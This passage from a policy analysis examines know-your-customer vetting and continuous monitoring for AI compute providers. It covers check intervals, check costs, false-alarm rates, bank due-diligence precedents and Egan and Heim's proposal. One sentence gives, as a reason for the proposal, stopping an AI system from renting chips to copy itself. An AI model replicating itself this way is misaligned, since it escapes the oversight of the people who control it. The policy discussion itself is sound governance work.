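| Tiers of benefit | Reward better security | Carries over with changes | Faster approval, higher limits and less paperwork, with equal monitoring at every tier |
| Business-partner requirements | Reach companies that customs cannot vet | Carries over with changes | Duties for resellers, plus separate sub-accounts |
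| Random inspection | Deters smuggling and tests the vetting | Carries over with changes | Random audits of ownership files and logs |
| Incident reporting | Protects later shipments | Carries over with changes | Reports within hours |
| Suspension and appeal | Removes unsafe members and corrects mistakes | Carries over with changes | A quick return to ordinary limits, a separate decision on cut-off and a ruling within days |
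| Seals and chain of custody | Show tampering and who held the goods | No direct counterpart for workloads | Usage logs, with attestation where software rarely changes |
| Fewer inspections as a reward | Frees inspectors for other cargo | No direct counterpart | None: monitoring continues for everyone |

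## What has to be verified continuously, and at what cost

Even a provider that monitors every account can't check everything about every customer all the time. Reading a meter takes almost no work, but tracing who owns a company can take an analyst days. How often a provider should check a fact depends on how fast the fact can change, how much harm someone could do before the next check, and how much work the check takes.

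A single check is enough for a fact that practically never changes. Periodic checks suit facts that change slowly, as long as a change can't do much harm before the next check. Continuous verification makes sense when a fact can change in minutes, the change can do serious harm within hours, and a machine can do the checking. A provider can also check in response to an event, such as news of a merger.

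### Exposure between checks

Take a customer that rents 500 H100s around the clock. A thief takes over the account at a random moment, and only the next scheduled check reveals it. On average the takeover happens halfway between two checks, so the thief has the chips for half the interval:

mean exposure = number of chips × interval ÷ 2

With yearly checks, this comes to 500 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 2.19 million GPU-hours. The table uses the same $5 per GPU-hour and 40 percent of peak speed as before.

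| Time between checks | Mean exposure in chip-hours | Value | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,190,000 | $10.95 million | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| One day | 6,000 | $30,000 | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| One hour | 250 | $1,250 | 3.6 × 10^20 |

With yearly checks, the average thief gets almost enough computing to train DeepSeek-V3. Hourly checks prevent that, but the thief would still get 250 chip-hours, enough for two attacks like the earlier hospital attack.

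A thief who knows the schedule can start just after a check and double these figures. But victims often notice a theft before any check. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted 14 days, which on this account would be 168,000 chip-hours. A yearly check would therefore rarely expose a thief before the victim noticed, and a monthly check by itself would take about as long as waiting for the victim to notice.

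Attackers can also use leaked keys very quickly. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, cites a security firm's finding that attackers used Amazon cloud keys within two minutes after the keys appeared on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

### The price of a check

Checking more often reduces the losses but costs more. If a check costs c and the provider repeats it every T years, it spends c/T a year. If a harmful change happens λ times a year on average and then does damage at a rate of h a year, the losses average λhT/2. The total is lowest when

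T = √(2c / λh)

We assume the 500-chip account has a 5 percent chance of takeover each year, and we count only the stolen computing, worth $21.9 million a year. If an analyst does each check for $100, checking about every five days costs the least overall. If software does it for a tenth of a cent, the best interval is about 22 minutes. Automation makes each check 100,000 times cheaper but justifies only about 316 times as many checks, because the best checking frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per check.

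The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily and that the check always works. It is a poor guide to a one-hour attack, which may end before the next check even when checks are frequent. Low-limit keys and spending caps do more against short attacks because they work before anyone has noticed a problem.

The next table applies the same reasoning to seven facts about a customer.

| Fact | How fast it can change | Harm before a yearly check | Cost of a check | When to check |
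|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Rarely | Usually little | Hours of staff time | Once, then after a merger or change of name |
| Ownership | Stable for years, then different in a day | A forbidden parent could train a large model | Hours, or days for a complicated group | Yearly, and whenever a sale or large loan comes to light |
| Sanctions status | Overnight | Months of illegal service | Almost nothing per name, plus staff to clear false matches | Whenever a government changes its list |
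| Authorized staff | Weekly in a large organization | Former employees keep their access | Little, if the customer links its staff directory | At each departure, with a review every few months |
| Credentials | Within minutes | Millions of stolen chip-hours | A fraction of a cent | Continuously |
| Scale of use | Within minutes | A customer passes a legal limit unnoticed | Almost nothing, since the provider already bills for it | Continuously |
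| Type of workload | Within minutes | A customer finishes training a forbidden model | Little for a classifier, a lot for a human reviewer | Continuously by machine for large accounts, by a person after an alarm |

Sanctions status is unusual because a customer can become forbidden without doing anything. When the Commerce Department put Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, a provider that screened its customers on the first of each month would have missed the listing for eight days.

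Repeating such a search costs little compared with dealing with the results. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study of 19 large US banks, found that they employed over 915 people and spent about $173 million on sanctions compliance. Their median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million.

### False alarms

Most customers are innocent, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are misused, and its monitor catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts. The monitor would miss two cases and raise 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 would be real.

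The provider could run a second test on the 1,018 flagged accounts. If that test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. Real tests may do worse, because an unusual but legal research job may trigger a false alarm on both.

Frequent checks multiply false alarms. Kimpson's current monitor raised one in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, one monitor on each of 100,000 accounts would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A provider therefore can't simply run a research prototype on every account and send the alarms to its staff.

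The response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are wrong. Cutting off all 1,018 flagged accounts would stop the work of about 1,000 honest customers. Asking each customer to log in again might take two minutes, or about 33 hours in total for the honest ones. This would stop a thief who has only a copied key, but not a customer who is misusing their own account.

### Bank accounts as a rival model

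Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. They check customers when an account opens and monitor transactions until it closes. US banks must identify a customer and its beneficial owners, assess its risk, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department.

A compute account is more like a bank account than a shipping container. Compute and bank accounts can both stay open for years while the customer decides every day what to do with them, and a thief can use either from another country.

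Until February 2026, US banks had to verify a business customer's owners every time the customer opened another account, even if they had done so recently. The regulator FinCEN lifted that requirement by order that month, and in November it proposed making the change permanent, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

Gayed (2026) explains in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form* that, under the proposal, banks would check a business's owners when it opens its first account. They would check again only if new facts cast doubt on the earlier information or if their own risk procedures called for it. FinCEN estimates that covered institutions open about 5.46 million business accounts a year, but concedes that it has limited information for this estimate.

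Banks will still monitor transactions, so this change is not a return to one-time vetting. The old rule tied ownership checks to opening an account, but a company that opens a savings account is no more likely to have new owners than one that doesn't. A compute provider would make the same mistake if it investigated ownership every time a customer started a job.

A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, while a compute provider usually sees how many chips a customer used but not what for. Banks can also sometimes recover stolen money. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN recovery program, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, or about 26 percent. Stolen chip-hours can't be returned, so a compute provider has more reason to stop a suspicious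 job while it is running.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banking and would apply it in full only above a threshold, initially set at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of developers. They expected more developers to be covered as training runs grew, and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly.

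A provider would record the customer's registration, directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would also need birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer was subletting to. Egan and Heim also want to ensure that each customer is a genuine legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from renting chips to copy itself.

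The provider would then keep monitoring use at a high level. Two kinds of change would lead it to reconsider its assessment:

- The customer's contract changes so that it crosses the threshold, or it buys more computing than its stated project should need.
- The pattern of use doesn't fit the stated purpose. For example, a customer that said it would run a finished model appears to be training one.

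Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on a US blacklist, unclear funding, managers with links to research institutions in a country of concern, large data transfers to such a country, or a request for far more computing than today's best models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and a government team might do its own spot checks.

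The proposal scales well because the provider meters usage continuously and investigates the customer only when the readings warrant it. But both triggers concern how much computing the customer uses or what the computing is used for. The sale of the Danish start-up would set off neither, because the same engineers continued the same job. The scheme needs a third trigger for changes in ownership.

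Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the government has since eliminated most of the reporting for it. Providers will now have to rely more on foreign registers, commercial databases and what customers say about themselves.

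### What banks' reports achieve

Banks and other US businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. A compute scheme would produce far fewer reports, but the banks' experience gives some idea of how useful those reports might be.

The best evidence that bank filings are useful comes from investigators. In 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could find at least one filing on the main suspect in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing, so filings seem to help more with suspects investigators already know about. At the FBI, 38.8 percent of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a filing, as were 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism.

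A link doesn't prove that the filing helped, because someone who runs a busy restaurant may generate cash reports for innocent reasons. About 90 percent of users who answered a FinCEN survey said the data helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

The Bank Policy Institute found that its 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. That is about 25 alerts per report and 25 reports per inquiry, or roughly 600 alerts per inquiry. This is a lot of work for each inquiry, though the institute represents banks, which would like lighter rules, and investigators can read a report without calling the bank that filed it.

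Reports of large cash transactions look worse, since law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 percent of them between 2014 and 2023, according to a GAO review covered in regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972. If the government had adjusted for inflation, the limit would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports a year since 2014. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without making the rest less useful to law enforcement.

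As ordinary projects grow, more harmless customers will cross a fixed compute threshold. Semafor points out that better training methods keep reducing the compute a powerful model needs, so a dangerous project may stay below the threshold. A regulator would have to review the threshold at least yearly and look at more than one number.

Banks also get little information about which reports were useful. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found that law enforcement agencies mostly didn't record how they used the reports, so FinCEN couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback. Anthony (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, says FinCEN still doesn't publish all the data the law requires. A compute regulator should record the outcome of each report from the start, because providers need that information to correct their monitors.

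Reports also take time to write. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that put the average at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At that rate, reporting all 1,018 of a provider's alarms would take about 21,800 hours, or nearly 11 years of one person's work. Reporting only the 26 that survived a second test would take about 560 hours. Penalties for failing to report encourage companies to report every alarm, so a compute law should also protect a provider that investigated an alarm and reasonably decided not to report it.

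### Objections to continuous monitoring

Customers worry that monitoring will expose their secrets. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes how French AI experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to report how much computing a foreign customer's training run would use and when it would finish, which would be valuable to a competitor even without the code.

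Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the necessary data and share some records with outside companies for marketing. This is a good answer for scale of use but a weaker one for workload type, because detailed machine readings can reveal something about the customer's data. A law could require providers to delete those readings after, say, 30 days unless an investigation is open.

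Banks seldom compete with the businesses they lend to, but large compute providers build AI models or invest in companies that do. Monitoring customers could therefore let providers spy on competitors. Semafor gives the example of a start-up that rents from Microsoft to build a rival to ChatGPT. Microsoft, a major investor in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, would learn of the project and have to report it.

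Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition because the rules would cover only customers with very large workloads. That isn't very reassuring, since those customers are the most likely to compete with the providers. Providers could keep the monitoring staff separate from the people who build and sell models, log every time someone views a customer's readings, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. Allison and Triolo go further and suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, and that American providers only confirm that they have done so.

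Providers can also depend too heavily on the customers they monitor. Brackett reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, got 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A provider in that position would hesitate to stop its main customer's job over an alarm that was probably false.

Compliance is a heavier burden for smaller banks, according to a GAO study described in regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). At the 11 institutions GAO examined, identity checks made up 29 percent of compliance costs and reporting another 28 percent. If a compute monitoring system cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 1,000 chips rented at $5 an hour per chip would spend at least 1.1 percent of its revenue on it, compared with about 0.01 percent for a provider with 100,000 chips, all rented at the same price.

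Egan and Heim think the burden would be low because only the largest providers can host customers above their threshold. But if small providers were exempt from every requirement, a developer could split a training run among them. A better compromise would spare small providers most ownership investigations and formal reports but still require metering, perhaps with free standard software from the government.

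Identity checks could drive customers away from US cloud providers. In 2023 a White House advisory committee warned that the checks would do "more harm than good" and could help Chinese cloud companies. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash* reports that Amazon's chief security officer co-wrote the committee's report, so the warning came partly from a company that would have had to pay for the checks. The worry is still reasonable. Allison and Triolo add that unilateral US rules could strengthen Europeans who want to restrict American providers.

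The November 2026 rule partly addresses this, since a restricted customer that wants more than 758 H100s can't avoid it by switching foreign providers, though a German developer that dislikes monitoring can still switch to avoid being monitored. Egan and Heim eventually want an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and lists countries with weak safeguards. Until one exists, the checks least likely to drive customers away are probably those they hardly notice, such as the metering already used to bill them.

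The advisory committee also argued that skilled government hackers would easily get around identity checks. They probably would, but this is a better argument against relying on the initial check than against monitoring, because a hacker with a perfect false passport still has to use the machines. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity official, asked The Record whether other ways of finding malicious accounts might cost less and intrude less on privacy. Automatic checks on logins and use may be part of the answer.

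### More monitoring for larger accounts

A provider can reduce both false alarms and intrusion by matching its checks to what each account can do. Suppose 10 of the 20 misused accounts are among the provider's 1,000 largest. The same monitor, applied only to those 1,000, would raise nine true alarms and about ten false ones. Staff could reasonably investigate all 19. The smaller accounts would not be monitored this way, so they would still need cheap automatic protection.

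| Accounts | Automatic checks | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| All | Credentials, spending caps, metering and blacklist searches | Only when a customer fails a fresh login or a name matches |
| More than 512 chips | The above, plus a workload classifier and alerts about ownership | Review of alarms that survive a second test |
| Near the threshold for the most advanced models | The above, plus comparison with the customer's declarations | Full identity checks and a review of each large job |

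Trusted status would not move a customer to a row with lighter checks. A provider also should not rely much on its initial judgment of which customers are risky. The Bank Policy Institute's banks considered about 2.36 million customers high risk, but the median bank filed suspicious-activity reports on only about 6 percent of its high-risk customers.

AI could take over some of the human work, such as gathering the records behind an alarm. Thomson Reuters quotes a prediction that AI agents will lead banks to file more suspicious-activity reports, "not necessarily better and fewer". A provider should therefore use AI mainly to clear false alarms, and have a person approve anything sent to the government.

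Most of the data can stay with the providers. Under a US program known as Section 314(a), investigators send banks the names of people they suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their own records. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. BIS could use a similar system to ask every large provider about a suspected front company. It would learn which providers served the company, and could add up the compute used in a training run split among five of them, without receiving any provider's full customer list.

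A related program, Section 314(b), lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with one another. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 1.4 percent of the suspicious-activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. Compute providers would probably want a similar law before they compared information about their customers, given the antitrust risk. The banks' figures suggest that providers wouldn't share often if the law only permitted it, so the law might have to require sharing for customers near the threshold.
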